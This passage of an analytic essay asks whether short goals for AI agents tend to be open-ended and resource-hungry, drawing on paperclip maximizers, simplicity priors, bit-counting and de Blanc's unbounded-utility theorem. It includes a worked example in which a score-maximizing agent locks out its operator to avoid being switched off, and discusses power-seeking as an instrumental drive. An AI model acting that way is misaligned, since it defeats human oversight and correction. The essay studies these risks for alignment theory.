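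Bostrom had already argued in his 2003 paper that agents have reason to protect their goals. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips will not turn itself into a poet if it expects to make 10^20 paperclips as it is and only a million as a poet. Bostrom thinks the same applies to a friendly AI, which would not willingly become unfriendly, so he recommends building superintelligence with an explicit top goal.

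However, he limits the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal. People have competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument need not apply to them. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that people's values can change as they become smarter, and that other agents could be like people in this way. The reply to Henson therefore holds for an agent whose goal is already paperclips, but it does not show that training would produce a system with a goal so clearly separated from everything else it has learned. Ngo's argument that goals become simpler as intelligence grows applies only to agents whose goals change.

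The physicist David Deutsch, as Harris summarizes him, expects the AI systems we build to be extensions of our culture, much like descendants, and to inherit and improve on our values. Yudkowsky replies that what a machine does when switched on is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle. The paperclip example cannot settle their disagreement, because Deutsch could accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible and still expect nobody to build one.

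### One goal or sixteen

The agent in the example usually has a single goal, and some readers conclude that the danger depends on this. In a 2022 discussion, one LessWrong commenter argued that the paperclip AI is dangerous because its designers left out other primary goals, such as never harming anyone and shutting down when told to.

A commenter on Ngo's post, writing from memory, said Yudkowsky had replied on Twitter that a superintelligence wipes out humanity whether it wants to fill the universe with one thing or with sixteen.

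This reply holds for sixteen goals that have nothing to do with people, since all sixteen compete with us for the same matter. If one of the goals does concern people, the result depends on how the agent combines its goals. Suppose it values paperclips at 10 points a tonne and flourishing people at 9, and adds the points. It will turn every tonne into paperclips, even though it cares about people almost as much. If each goal instead has diminishing returns, the agent divides its resources. Suppose it maximizes √x + 0.1√y, where x is the matter used for paperclips and y the matter used for people. The best split gives y about 1% of the total, and 1% of a galaxy would be far more than humanity uses now.

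An agent with several goals could therefore be much less dangerous than the paperclip maximizer, but only if the right goal is among them and is somewhat protected from being outweighed by the others. A rule such as "shut down when told to" might offer a different kind of protection by ruling out certain actions, however much they would advance the agent's goals.

### Small shapes and short goals

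Ngo's argument relies heavily on simplicity. The squiggle example does not, though it is easy to assume that it does. In a 2024 comment under Ngo's post, Yudkowsky replied that it is unimportant that squiggles are small and simple, and that they could just as well be giant mechanical clocks. His point was that they have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective".

He then amended the comment to say that the objects are more likely to be small than chance would suggest, although none of his later predictions or policy arguments depend on their size. He expects small objects because an agent that earns one point per object does best by making tiny ones. Another commenter doubted that they would be small, because the later, more abstract features in image-recognition networks respond to large parts of a picture, and an AI that cared about such features might prefer large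 structures. If the agent's test is for whole dogs, for example, the smallest object that passes is still the size of a small dog.

Ngo objected that clocks are not very complicated either, and asked whether a misaligned AI's goals might be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how society should work. Yudkowsky said he would not be shocked if they were far more complicated than human goals. He thought the most obvious way this could happen was for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, to produce internal preferences much faster than evolution and learning did in humans, and for a significant fraction of those preferences to survive when the AI reflects on them. He considered the second step much less likely than the first. Alternatively, he said, detailed noise in the AI's first way of reflecting on its goals might become permanent.

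A complicated goal can still lead to a monotonous universe. Suppose an agent scores each gram of matter with a formula of 10,000 terms and adds up the scores. Some arrangement of matter will have the highest score per gram, and because the total is a sum of separate parts, the agent will make that arrangement everywhere. Yudkowsky's 2018 wording fits this case. He described a utility function whose maximum happens to be a tiny shape, and such a function need not be short. Ngo gives reasons to think that sums of this kind are simple, but an agent that fills space with copies of one thing need not have a short goal.

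Ngo also asked Yudkowsky for the odds that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day, and suggested "maybe 1:3 against". He said that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences spending most of their resources on tiny squiggles did not sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If he meant orders of magnitude in the odds, the probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 77% with an error of one order, or from about 0.3% to 97% with an error of two. The estimate shows little more than that Yudkowsky does not regard squiggles as the only likely outcome. It also concerns how a superintelligence would spend its resources, not how many short goals are open-ended.

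### One example and the frequency of its kind

According to LessWrong, paperclips suited the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build an AI with that goal, and because paperclips carry little of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war. These are good reasons for choosing an illustration, but an example chosen for them can't show what simple goals are usually like. The goal is also open-ended only because of its wording, "as many as possible", like the pi and paperclip goals in Bostrom's 2012 paper.

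The same entry lists other goals that could end badly, including two short ones, of which only the second is open-ended. An AI that wanted to eliminate cancer could do so by killing every human being. This would be a catastrophe, but it would not require other galaxies, and once no cancer remained, more resources could help only by keeping it from coming back. An AI that wanted to maximize the number of smiles might cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

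Replying to a critic under his post, Ngo wrote that the orthogonality thesis was always about which agents are possible, and never about which are likely. The paperclip maximizer likewise illustrates a possible agent without showing how likely such agents are, just as the number 2 shows that an even number can be prime but not how rare even primes are.

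## The case that simple goals come in every kind

An argument that short goals are usually open-ended has to account for the short goals that are not. Rohin Shah's examples of agents with no interest in resources include the twitching robot and an agent that always chooses "A". Others are easy to add, and none of the goals below takes more words than "make as many paperclips as possible".

| Goal | What it is about | What fully satisfies it |
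|---|---|---|
| Always take action A | The agent's actions | Never having done anything else |
| Switch off at once | The agent's own state | Being off |
| Take the largest reward now | The next input | Picking the best option at this step |
| Keep this reading at 20 | One sensor | A reading of 20 for as long as "keep" lasts |
| Check that one paperclip exists | What the agent knows about the world | Having seen one |

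None of these examples includes a quantity that more steel would increase. A sceptic concludes that favouring goals with short descriptions does not particularly favour resource-hungry ones. The obvious reply is that some of these examples are hardly goals.

### Goals and rules

A goal in the ordinary sense leaves the means open. Someone who wants a paperclip will buy one, or bend some wire if the shop is closed. A rule specifies the action, whatever the results. "Always take action A" is a rule, but anyone can write it as a utility function, and how they write it makes a large difference.

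Suppose an agent following the rule "always take A" can run for 1,000 steps, but an operator will turn it off after step 100 unless it takes action B once, which locks the operator out. If each A earns one point, an agent that obeys the rule collects 100 points and an agent that breaks it once collects 999. An agent that maximizes its total therefore breaks the rule to avoid being turned off. A commenter on Shah's post, who had co-written a paper that uses this kind of construction, pointed out that the fix is to give the agent no points after any departure from the rule. Breaking the rule at step 100 then yields 99 points, so the agent has no reason to do it. Only this second scoring expresses the rule, because the first amounts to "take A as often as possible", an ordinary open-ended goal that happens to concern actions. The power-seeking theorems also depend on whether a utility function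 may refer to actions.

The other four goals are less clear-cut. "Switch off at once" is a rule if it means "send the off command", but if it means "be off", an agent with a jammed switch would look for another way to switch off and would need whatever tools that took. "Take the largest reward now" requires the agent to compare options. It corresponds to what Mindermann and Armstrong call the greedy planner, which in most programming languages needs little more than a loop over the available actions. An agent that chooses this way never gives up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

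"Keep this reading at 20" is the weakest example. A thermostat has this goal, but a capable agent with the same goal would insulate the room and store fuel. If the goal has no end date, the agent could use ever more fuel, like the LessWrong agent that wants its button to stay pressed. "Check that one paperclip exists" is a goal in the ordinary sense, and an agent might complete it by glancing at a desk, provided it doesn't keep doubting what it saw.

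Defenders of the open-ended view can reply that their claim was about goals, so rules are no counterexample. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* supports them with its test of whether the shortest program that predicts a system models it as a maximizer. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot's twitches actually caused predicts nothing in advance, and the post compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch. The post then considers an agent that has to bring about those same consequences, given as an extremely specific description of the world that doesn't mention twitching. This agent would want more computing power, an accurate model of its surroundings, and protection against anyone turning it off. The two utility functions assign the same values, but only an agent that has to work out how to reach the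 outcome has a use for resources.

The sceptic replies that the defenders have changed their claim. If they set aside every short goal that does not reward planning, they are excluding the rules for a reason other than simplicity. Shah said the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about simple things, but that we have then assumed goal-directedness from the start. Another commenter on his post divided the argument into a reason why outcomes matter to the agent and an account of what a competent agent will then do. He thought there were good reasons for the first part, including that people train AI systems on outcomes. That may well be right, but it is a point about training rather than description length.

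The distinction also affects how much harm a mistake does. Shah considers a utility function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. He thinks slight errors become catastrophic when they concern a high-level idea that an agent pursues as a goal, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

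People follow simple rules too, not only trivial machines. Many people will not lie even when they are sure that a lie would help them and go undetected. One participant in a related forum discussion expected agents that deal with one another to face pressure to make visible commitments of this kind. Another complained that utility theory makes rule-based ethics look very complicated, although plenty of people live by such ethics. Because these people also have goals, their example suggests that a short rule can restrain a goal, but it does not show that a capable agent could run on rules alone.

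### Short in which language

The table's entries are short in English because English already has words for actions, readings and paperclips. A formal comparison has to start from a particular set of basic terms, and the ranking of goals depends on which terms are in that set.

One could describe goals in a language whose basic terms are a program's current input, its current output, the step number and ordinary arithmetic. In that language, "output A" takes a few symbols, and "keep input 3 at 20" takes a few more. Counting paperclips could take thousands of bits, because a programmer would have to describe how objects give rise to inputs, which requires some geometry, some optics and a rule for recognizing bent wire, and then add a method for estimating how many paperclips lie where no camera points. A commenter under Ngo's first post, who treated AI systems as functions from digital inputs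 to digital outputs, concluded that goals about configurations of the universe are not simple at all, even if they can be added up over space and time.

In a language whose basic terms are positions, times and kinds of matter, Ngo's sum over small regions becomes a short program that goes through every region and adds 1 if the matter in it has a certain shape. "Output A" is harder to express, because the programmer has to specify which lump of matter is the agent and which electrical events inside it count as its outputs. Picking one atom out of the roughly 10^50 in the Earth takes about 166 bits, unless some landmark shortens the description. "This reading" has the same difficulty, because the language has no word for "this".

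The constant c in the invariance theorem has to cover all the bits needed to translate between vocabularies. Suppose the input-output language describes "output A" in 20 bits and the paperclip count in 2,000, while the physical language needs 200 bits for the first and 60 for the second. This is consistent with the theorem as long as c is at least 1,940 bits. A simplicity prior based on the input-output language favours "output A" by a factor of 2^1980, and one based on the physical language favours the paperclips by a factor of 2^140. Arguments about whether a limit adds ten bits or forty to a goal's description are about differences far smaller than c.

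The choice of language matters less when two goals share most of their vocabulary. "Count the paperclips" and "count the paperclips up to 1,000" use the same definition of a paperclip, so a change of language will usually lengthen or shorten both by about the same amount. The choice matters most when comparing different kinds of goal, such as a rule about actions and a goal about matter, as the sceptic's table does.

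Mindermann and Armstrong rule out perverse languages with a condition on six basic operations, such as turning a policy into a reward tailored to it or a reward into its negative. They call a language "c-reasonable" if certain combinations of these operations never lengthen a description by more than c bits. The condition suits their purpose, but it cannot settle the dispute about paperclips, because a language can describe operations on rewards and policies briefly whether or not it has words for matter.

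Simplicity can be measured for policies or for utility functions. In the forum discussion mentioned above, one participant proposed a prior that favours simple policies as a good first approximation, supplemented by simple utility functions where that fails. Under a prior on policies, "output A" is very simple, and a competent paperclip maximizer is very complex because its policy includes a model of the world and a method of planning. Short rules like "output A" are also simple under a prior on utility functions, because the reward designed to fit each one is short.

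A defender might say that we should measure a goal's simplicity in the language the agent itself thinks in, and that a highly capable agent must have good concepts for the physical world. That seems plausible, but such an agent also needs concepts for its own actions and inputs. If it has both sets of concepts, it can state goals of both kinds briefly, which is all the sceptic claims.

Some very capable programs have no concept of matter. In the comments on Shah's post, one reader observed that chess programs had become superhuman without ever trying to close other programs to free up memory, although Omohundro's chess robot might lead us to expect it. Another described how a chess program could learn to do so. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, uses a neural network to guide its search through a tree of possible moves. A very wide search can exhaust the computer's memory,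 and the operating system may then close other programs to recover some. With more memory, the search evaluates positions better, so training could reinforce wide searches early in the game. The program would gain resources without having any concept of them. This scenario is hypothetical and depends on a badly set memory limit, but it shows that a program whose goal refers only to chess could still have side effects outside the game.

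### Whether better concepts change a goal

Ngo argues that intelligence compresses a mind's representations, including its goals, which gives a reason to expect convergence on one language. The LessWrong commenter sunwillrise accepted most of this argument but rejected the conclusion, objecting that a goal is simple only relative to an ontology, the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world.

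Their example is an unintelligent AI that must pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the integers 1 to 10. Listing which of the ten are allowed takes ten bits, one for each number. When the AI becomes smarter, it understands that it has to pick an even number, which takes three bits to specify if "even" is one of eight concepts it has available. Its goal now has a shorter description, but the same five numbers satisfy it. In sunwillrise's view, the AI has found shorter descriptions for nearly everything, including its goal, rather than searching the possible goals for the simplest one. Squiggle maximization is simple in a different sense, because it is among the shortest goals that the new ontology can express. The compression argument gives no reason for an agent to switch from its old goal to that one.

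The example depends on there being only ten numbers. If someone offers the AI a 12, "even" covers it but the original list doesn't. A shorter description can thus extend a goal to cases the longer one didn't cover. The argument for open-ended goals depends on this kind of extension for its claim that a rule about the world applies everywhere. Sunwillrise could answer that a faithful translation would be "even and no more than ten", which takes a few more bits. The dispute is over whether a mind under pressure to compress would keep those bits.

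Ngo replied that no translation can both preserve every old goal and make it short. His flat-earther could keep wanting to reach the edge of the Earth only by supposing that the known laws of physics are wrong, that all the photographs from space are fakes and that conspirators run the government. Ngo thinks whatever pushes us to simplify our beliefs also pushes us away from suppositions like these. The person will settle on a similar goal that is simple in the new ontology, and several old goals may become the same new one.

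He thinks the same happens, less strongly, to concepts that turn out to be untidy rather than mistaken. Suppose someone has a goal about air and discovers that air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. They then have to decide whether slightly different proportions, or the same mixture at a very different pressure, still count as air. Deciding each case separately makes the goal complicated, so they might switch to a goal about "gas", until a deeper theory makes that concept untidy too.

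Sunwillrise answered that they had never assumed the translation was reversible, and agreed that several old goals could merge into one. But they still expected that a goal translated into the new ontology, and then viewed through the old one, would differ only slightly from the original, while Ngo did not. Who is right depends largely on how often new knowledge makes the concepts in a goal stop making sense. "The edge of the Earth" stopped making sense when people discovered that the Earth is round, but "paperclip" and "a warm room" still made sense after the discovery of atoms.

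Even if Ngo is right about the mechanism, it doesn't reliably lead to open-ended goals. A flat-earther who settles for going into space or reaching the poles would need only one voyage. Ngo's other suggestion, pushing back the frontiers of human exploration, is open-ended, but he describes it as the more metaphorical reading.

Another commenter, rif a. sauros, objected that more intelligent minds may represent any particular thing more compactly but also represent more things. The commenter is more intelligent than a mouse but doesn't have a more compressed representation of differential calculus, because the mouse has none. The mathematician Terence Tao probably has a more compact grasp of calculus than the commenter, but he also knows a great deal of mathematics that the commenter can't represent at all. Goals seem to follow the same pattern. A dog's goals look more complex than those of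 a paramecium, a single-celled animal, and ours look more complex than a dog's. Tao wants to prove theorems whose statements most people couldn't follow. Sunwillrise added that their own moral goals had not become simpler since childhood, and that each time they grew wiser, they better appreciated the details of what they care about.

Sunwillrise also considered a reply on Ngo's behalf, that a mind with finer concepts might be able to formulate very short goals that a cruder mind could not. But the same concepts should also make new medium and long goals possible, so the reply gives no reason to expect the short ones to prevail.

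The comparison between the three animals undermines the step from "more intelligent" to "has a short goal", but it is weak evidence, because evolution shaped the goals of all three and they differ in much besides intelligence. It also doesn't refute Ngo, who needs only some of an agent's goals to have the squiggle form and can allow any number of complicated ones as well. But if the number of goals grows with ability, anyone who expects the short, open-ended ones to direct the agent's behaviour has to explain why they would prevail over the rest. Ngo tries to do this by appealing to systematic principles, though he does not claim to have proved it.

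### What behaviour reveals about goals

We can't settle the question by watching capable agents and crediting each with the simplest goal that fits its behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that some of the shortest pairs of reward function and planner that fit a given policy are absurd. Without a preference for short pairs, the problem is worse, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

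The appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong gives an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and calling is rational under both.

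Negating a reward never makes its description much longer. "As many paperclips as possible" and "as few paperclips as possible" differ by a minus sign, so a simplicity prior gives them nearly equal weight. The goals Ngo regards as simplest, sums over the whole world, therefore come in pairs, and many pairs contain a goal with a natural stopping point, such as a world without paperclips. An agent that wanted few paperclips might still seek power to prevent other people from making them, but it would do so for security, not because its goal is unbounded.

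Changing the measure of simplicity does not help either. Mindermann and Armstrong consider two measures that include running time, one adding the number of operations to the program's length and the other adding the logarithm of that number. The greedy planner is slow because it has to run the whole policy once for every available action to see which one earns the 1. They describe a faster planner that can read the reward function's code. When it recognizes a policy wrapped up as a reward, it unwraps the policy and runs it once, so the absurd pair is only slightly slower than the policy alone. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the standard absurd pairs, but one could divide the possible states into two groups and use one absurd pair for each, spreading the complexity in whatever proportion is needed.

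They also argue that the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the absurd ones. For example, seeing the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person's values has to state how large each such bias is and decide what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about between cultures and sometimes with themselves. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is qualitative. They conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions.

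The result assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the rival explanations all predict the same behaviour, including whether the agent would take over a steelworks. They differ in the goals they attribute to the agent, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to help it. The result therefore leaves open whether a preference for short goals could help to predict an unfamiliar agent from a limited sample of its behaviour. Assuming that the planner is competent over long periods and that the reward is about the state of the world would rule out the standard absurd pairs of planner and reward. Mindermann and Armstrong say we need assumptions of this kind, and defenders of the open-ended view make both.

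### Goals that reward planning

Under those assumptions, the sceptic has to concede that resource-hungry goals may be common among short goals about the world that give an agent a reason to plan. Such goals often use words like "more", "keep", "every" or "as long as possible", and each of these gives the agent a use for further resources. Even the thermostat's goal became resource-hungry once "keep" had no time limit.

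The two sides may therefore be talking about different fractions. Suppose that, in some agreed language, rules and one-step goals make up 90% of the weight of all short goals, and that 70% of the rest are open-ended. Then the sceptic is right that few short goals are open-ended, only 7% by weight, but 70% of the short goals that would make a capable system a long-range planner are open-ended. The 7% figure matters if a system gets its goal by something like a random draw from short programs. The 70% figure matters if people build or select systems for tasks that need planning, because an agent that always outputs "A" will fail those tasks.

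Nobody has measured either fraction, and the figures above are only illustrative. The second fraction need not be large, because a goal about the world can take planning to achieve and still be bounded. For example, if the goal is "there is a paperclip somewhere", planning earns no further reward once one exists.

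## How many bits a limit costs

People who disagree about whether simple goals have limits often say that a limit adds bits to a goal's description, or that it adds hardly any, without counting them. Counting them requires a language for describing goals, and a very small invented one is enough to show what the count depends on.

Suppose the language has 16 symbols, so each symbol takes 4 bits. The symbol "clip" is a test for whether something is a paperclip. "Count" gives the number of things that pass a test, and "exists" gives 1 if anything passes and 0 otherwise. The other symbols include "min", "equal", "log", "exp", "negate" and "divide", and a number k has its own code. "Log" gives the logarithm of 1 + n, so that an empty world doesn't score minus infinity.

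| Goal, for n paperclips | Program | Bits | Weight, with "count clip" as 1 | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | count clip | 8 | 1 | open-ended |
| At least one | exists clip | 8 | 1 | satiable |
| As many as possible up to k | min count clip k | 12 + code for k | at most 1/16 for all k together | satiable |
| Exactly k | equal count clip k | 12 + code for k | at most 1/16 for all k together | satiable |
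| Logarithm of the number | log count clip | 12 | 1/16 | open-ended |
| −e^(−n/k) | negate exp negate divide count clip k | 24 + code for k | at most 1/65,536 for all k together | open-ended, with a ceiling |

The last row drops the "1 −" from the curved function 1 − e^(−n/k) because the constant would add another symbol without affecting any choice.

The satiable goals have slightly more weight than the open-ended ones, about 1.12 versus 1.06. In each group, a single two-symbol program accounts for almost all of the weight.

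### Adding up every possible cap

The cap gives an infinite family of goals, one for each k, so the comparison has to add up the weights of the whole family. Kraft's inequality simplifies the sum. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a codeword ends, then the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the inequality for infinite lists of codewords.

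To see why, we can write the numbers between 0 and 1 in binary. The codeword 01 corresponds to all the numbers that begin 0.01, which make up a quarter of the interval, and a codeword of l bits corresponds to a stretch of length 2^(−l). Two stretches can overlap only if one codeword begins with the other, which never happens, so the lengths of all the stretches add up to at most 1.

A capped goal takes 12 bits plus the codeword for the cap k, so all the capped goals together weigh at most 2^(−12), a sixteenth of the 2^(−8) weight of the uncapped goal, "count clip". Having endlessly many caps doesn't help the sceptic, because the more caps there are, the more bits it takes to pick one out.

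The sceptic can still point to other kinds of limit, such as limits on place, energy use or time. If four of the 16 symbols impose some kind of limit, each with its own number, then goals with one limit weigh at most 4/16 as much as the unlimited goal, goals with two limits at most 1/16, goals with three at most 1/64, and so on. Together they weigh at most a third as much as the unlimited goal. If eight of the symbols imposed limits, the limited versions together could weigh as much as the unlimited goal. So the result depends on what fraction of the symbols impose limits.

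### Why a million is cheap

The weight of a single capped goal depends on the code for k. One simple code writes k in binary and puts a zero in front for every digit after the first, so 5, which is 101, becomes 00101. An extra bit at the front can show whether the code gives k itself or the exponent of a power of ten, which makes the codes for powers of ten shorter.

In this code, a million takes 6 bits, one for the front and five for the exponent 6, while 1,000,003 takes 40. A goal capped at a million takes 18 bits and has 1/1,024 of the weight of "count clip". A goal capped at 1,000,003 takes 52 bits and has less than a ten-trillionth of that weight. Even 10^100, far more paperclips than there are atoms in the observable universe, takes only 14 bits, so some caps with short codes would never limit anything.

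A different code could give 1,000,003 a short codeword, but no code can do this for most numbers. A code of this kind has at most 512 codewords of nine bits or fewer, so at most 512 of the numbers up to a million can have one. The code's designer chooses which numbers get the short codewords. In a language that used powers of two instead of powers of ten, 1,048,576 would be round and a million would not.

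How much ten extra bits matter depends on the other evidence about the agent's goal. Ten observations would cancel them if each were twice as likely under a goal capped at a million paperclips as under an uncapped one. But an agent with this cap behaves like an uncapped agent until it reaches a million, unless someone offers it a gamble that could take it past that number, so watching it make a few hundred paperclips a day would provide no such observations.

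### Changing the vocabulary

"Count clip" and "exists clip" tie because each operation has its own symbol. The next table shows the number of bits needed under three other vocabularies. The first lacks "exists", and the shortest substitute is to cap the count at one. The second has "exists" but no "count", so a program has to go through every place and add 1 to a running total wherever it finds a paperclip, which might take seven symbols. The third measures quantities on a logarithmic scale, so a plain count needs an extra symbol to undo the logarithm.

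| Vocabulary | As many as possible | At least one | Capped at a million | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "count" and "exists" | 8 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| No "exists" | 8 | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| No "count" | 28 | 8 | 38 | 32 |
| Logarithmic quantities | 12 | 8 | 22 | 8 |

"At least one" falls behind the plain count by a factor of 64 when the vocabulary lacks "exists", and leads it by a factor of about a million when the vocabulary lacks "count". A capped count takes 10 more bits than the plain count in every row. The argument that a limit takes extra bits is therefore fairly robust for capped counts. It doesn't cover short satiable goals that involve no counting, and these are the goals whose rank changes with the vocabulary.

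Linguists who measure the complexity of words such as "some", "most" and "at least three" first have to choose a list of basic operators. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Steinert-Threlkeld, who measured the complexity of such words in a grammar with a published list of operators. He found that sets of words that balance simplicity and usefulness better also contain more monotone words. "At least three" is monotone because adding cases never makes it false, unlike "exactly three". Anyone who doubts these results can change the list of operators and repeat the measurement. The results are about words people use to communicate, which need not resemble an agent's goals.

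### De Blanc's theorem

A longer description might still be worthwhile if an agent with unbounded utility couldn't make decisions at all. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a result of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, for a simple setting where the environment is a function from numbers to numbers. De Blanc (2009) extended it to an agent that acts and perceives step by step in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*.

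The 2009 agent does not know what world it is in. It gives some probability to every world that a computer program could simulate, and a computable rule sets a minimum for each of these probabilities. Giving each program a weight that shrinks with its length, as a simplicity prior does, meets this condition. The agent's utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions and has no upper bound. It also has to be possible to compute, from the beginning of a sequence, guarantees that the utility will be at least some amount, and these guarantees must have no upper limit. The proof then has five steps:

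1. For any target m, a program can find a series of perceptions that guarantees utility of at least m. It tries all the candidates in parallel, since some of the calculations may never finish.
2. So any program that prints a number N can be turned into a world that shows the agent perceptions worth at least N. The description of this world is longer than the program by only a modest amount.
3. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function f stayed above B, one could write a program that looked up its own position m in the list and printed f(m). Then B(m) would be at least f(m), which is a contradiction.
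4. The agent's minimum probabilities are computable, so B also overtakes 1 divided by the probability of the corresponding world infinitely often. For infinitely many worlds, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1.
5. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 has no finite value.

For example, suppose describing a world takes 1,000 bits for its machinery and 20 more for its utility, 10^1000. Its probability is about 10^(−307), so it adds about 10^693 to the expected utility. Short programs can describe numbers far larger than 10^1000.

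Experience doesn't help the agent, because these worlds can begin by reproducing everything it has seen. They also ignore its actions, so the problem affects every policy. If utility is never negative, as with a count, every policy has infinite expected utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer making paperclips to doing nothing. The lottery with endlessly doubling prizes causes the same problem, but in de Blanc's setting the problem comes from the agent's beliefs, without anyone having to offer a lottery.

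The logarithm of the count doesn't help either, since it also has no upper bound. In the 2007 setting, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

### Whether a maximizer needs a ceiling

De Blanc calls his assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. The theorem does not directly cover an agent that cares about actual paperclips. But if such an agent gives some probability to worlds with arbitrarily many paperclips, in the way the proof requires, much the same argument seems to apply. Ngo's phrase "in our light cone" wouldn't prevent this on its own, because even though the light cone has a definite edge, an agent that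 is unsure about physics might think it could hold arbitrarily many squiggles.

De Blanc lists three alternatives to a bounded utility function. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, though whether its expected utility is then finite depends on the function. It could have an uncomputable utility function, such as the description length of its perceptions. Or it could consider fewer worlds. He writes that a bounded utility function may be the simplest approach.

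The forum post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a similar problem without assuming a utility function or any particular beliefs about the world. It starts with a poor outcome X0 and a series of outcomes X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last, so that the agent would swap any of them for an even chance of the next one or X0. Now take a lottery that gives X0 with probability 1/2, X1 with probability 1/4, X2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each prize with the gamble the agent prefers should make the lottery better. But the resulting probabilities are the same as in the original lottery, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

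According to the post, the easiest escape is to give up unbounded utilities, though it's not clear we get to reject them, since they are a statement about our preferences. Several commenters preferred to restrict the lotteries. One accepted unbounded utility if extremely good and bad outcomes are sufficiently unlikely, but a simplicity prior doesn't make them unlikely enough, since a huge number can have a short description. Another pointed out that the argument fails if only finitely many outcomes are possible. This is physically plausible because a region of space can hold only a limited amount of data, but it would reassure an agent only if the agent were certain of the physics.

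A ceiling also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter (2025) give general utility functions to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once and gets utility 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. Its utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. To guarantee a best policy, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. In their setting, which has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded.

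All of this concerns ideal agents. A trained system that counts paperclips and compares a hundred plausible futures will get finite averages and can act on them. But as it considered more and stranger worlds, its choices would increasingly depend on whichever far-fetched world had the most paperclips. One commenter on the post observed that people don't make everyday decisions as though expected utilities diverge, and a machine need not follow the theory more closely than people do.

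If we still require a ceiling, the shortest one for a count in the toy language is a cap, which adds 4 bits plus the code for k. The curved function adds 16 bits plus the code for k. If the language had a symbol for n/(1 + n), which rises towards 1 without reaching it, a ceiling would add 4 bits and need no number. If the agent stores every quantity in 64 bits, no count can go above about 1.8 × 10^19, whatever the goal, so the goal has a ceiling without any added bits.

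The requirement rules out "count clip" and "log count clip", but not "exists clip", which is already bounded. Even if the language has a symbol for n/(1 + n), the satiable goals now outweigh the open-ended ones by about 18 to 1. Without "exists", the ratio is about 2 to 1. De Blanc's theorem therefore weakens the case that simple goals tend to be open-ended, although whether a satiable goal also limits the resources an agent seeks is a separate question.

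### Whose language

Fixing the language would remove some of this uncertainty. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) points out that a search that runs all programs in parallel and keeps the shortest one that works gives steadily better upper bounds on a description length. Only about a billion programs are shorter than 30 bits.

Mathematics alone seems unable to supply the language for counting bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference computer amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and suggests that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a computer is. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller reasoned that an unnatural computer should be hard for others to emulate. He therefore studied a process in which universal computers emulate one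 another at random, and looked for the long-run share of each. He proved that no stable shares exist for the set of all computers, and thinks the reason suggests that any other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set to a subclass might help, but someone would have to choose the subclass.

The agent itself could make that choice. In Simplicity Theory, which *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) sets out, the describing machine must be the observer, with the observer's knowledge and computing abilities. Something the observer has met before may have a very short description, its address in memory. If an agent's factory has a quota of 1,003 boxes, and the agent has already worked out that they hold 1,000,003 items in total, then a cap of 1,000,003 would have a short description for that agent and a long one for anybody else. A limit that people mention often enough could have a description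 as short as a word.

Another proposal fits the language to the agent's behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes Kosoy's method, which searches for the pair of a utility function and a machine with the largest gap between the complexity of the utility function and that of any policy that pursues it at least as well as the agent's.

Researchers do not fully agree on how language models represent quantity, one of the concepts that matter here. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduced the models' internal activations to a single line and found that they compress numbers much as a logarithmic scale does. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) argues that the encoding is linear. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the two findings are compatible, because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly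 straight over short stretches, so a simple linear readout can still recover the numbers. In its measurements, the logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in the distances between the models' representations of different numbers, and the number of digits accounted for 8–15%.

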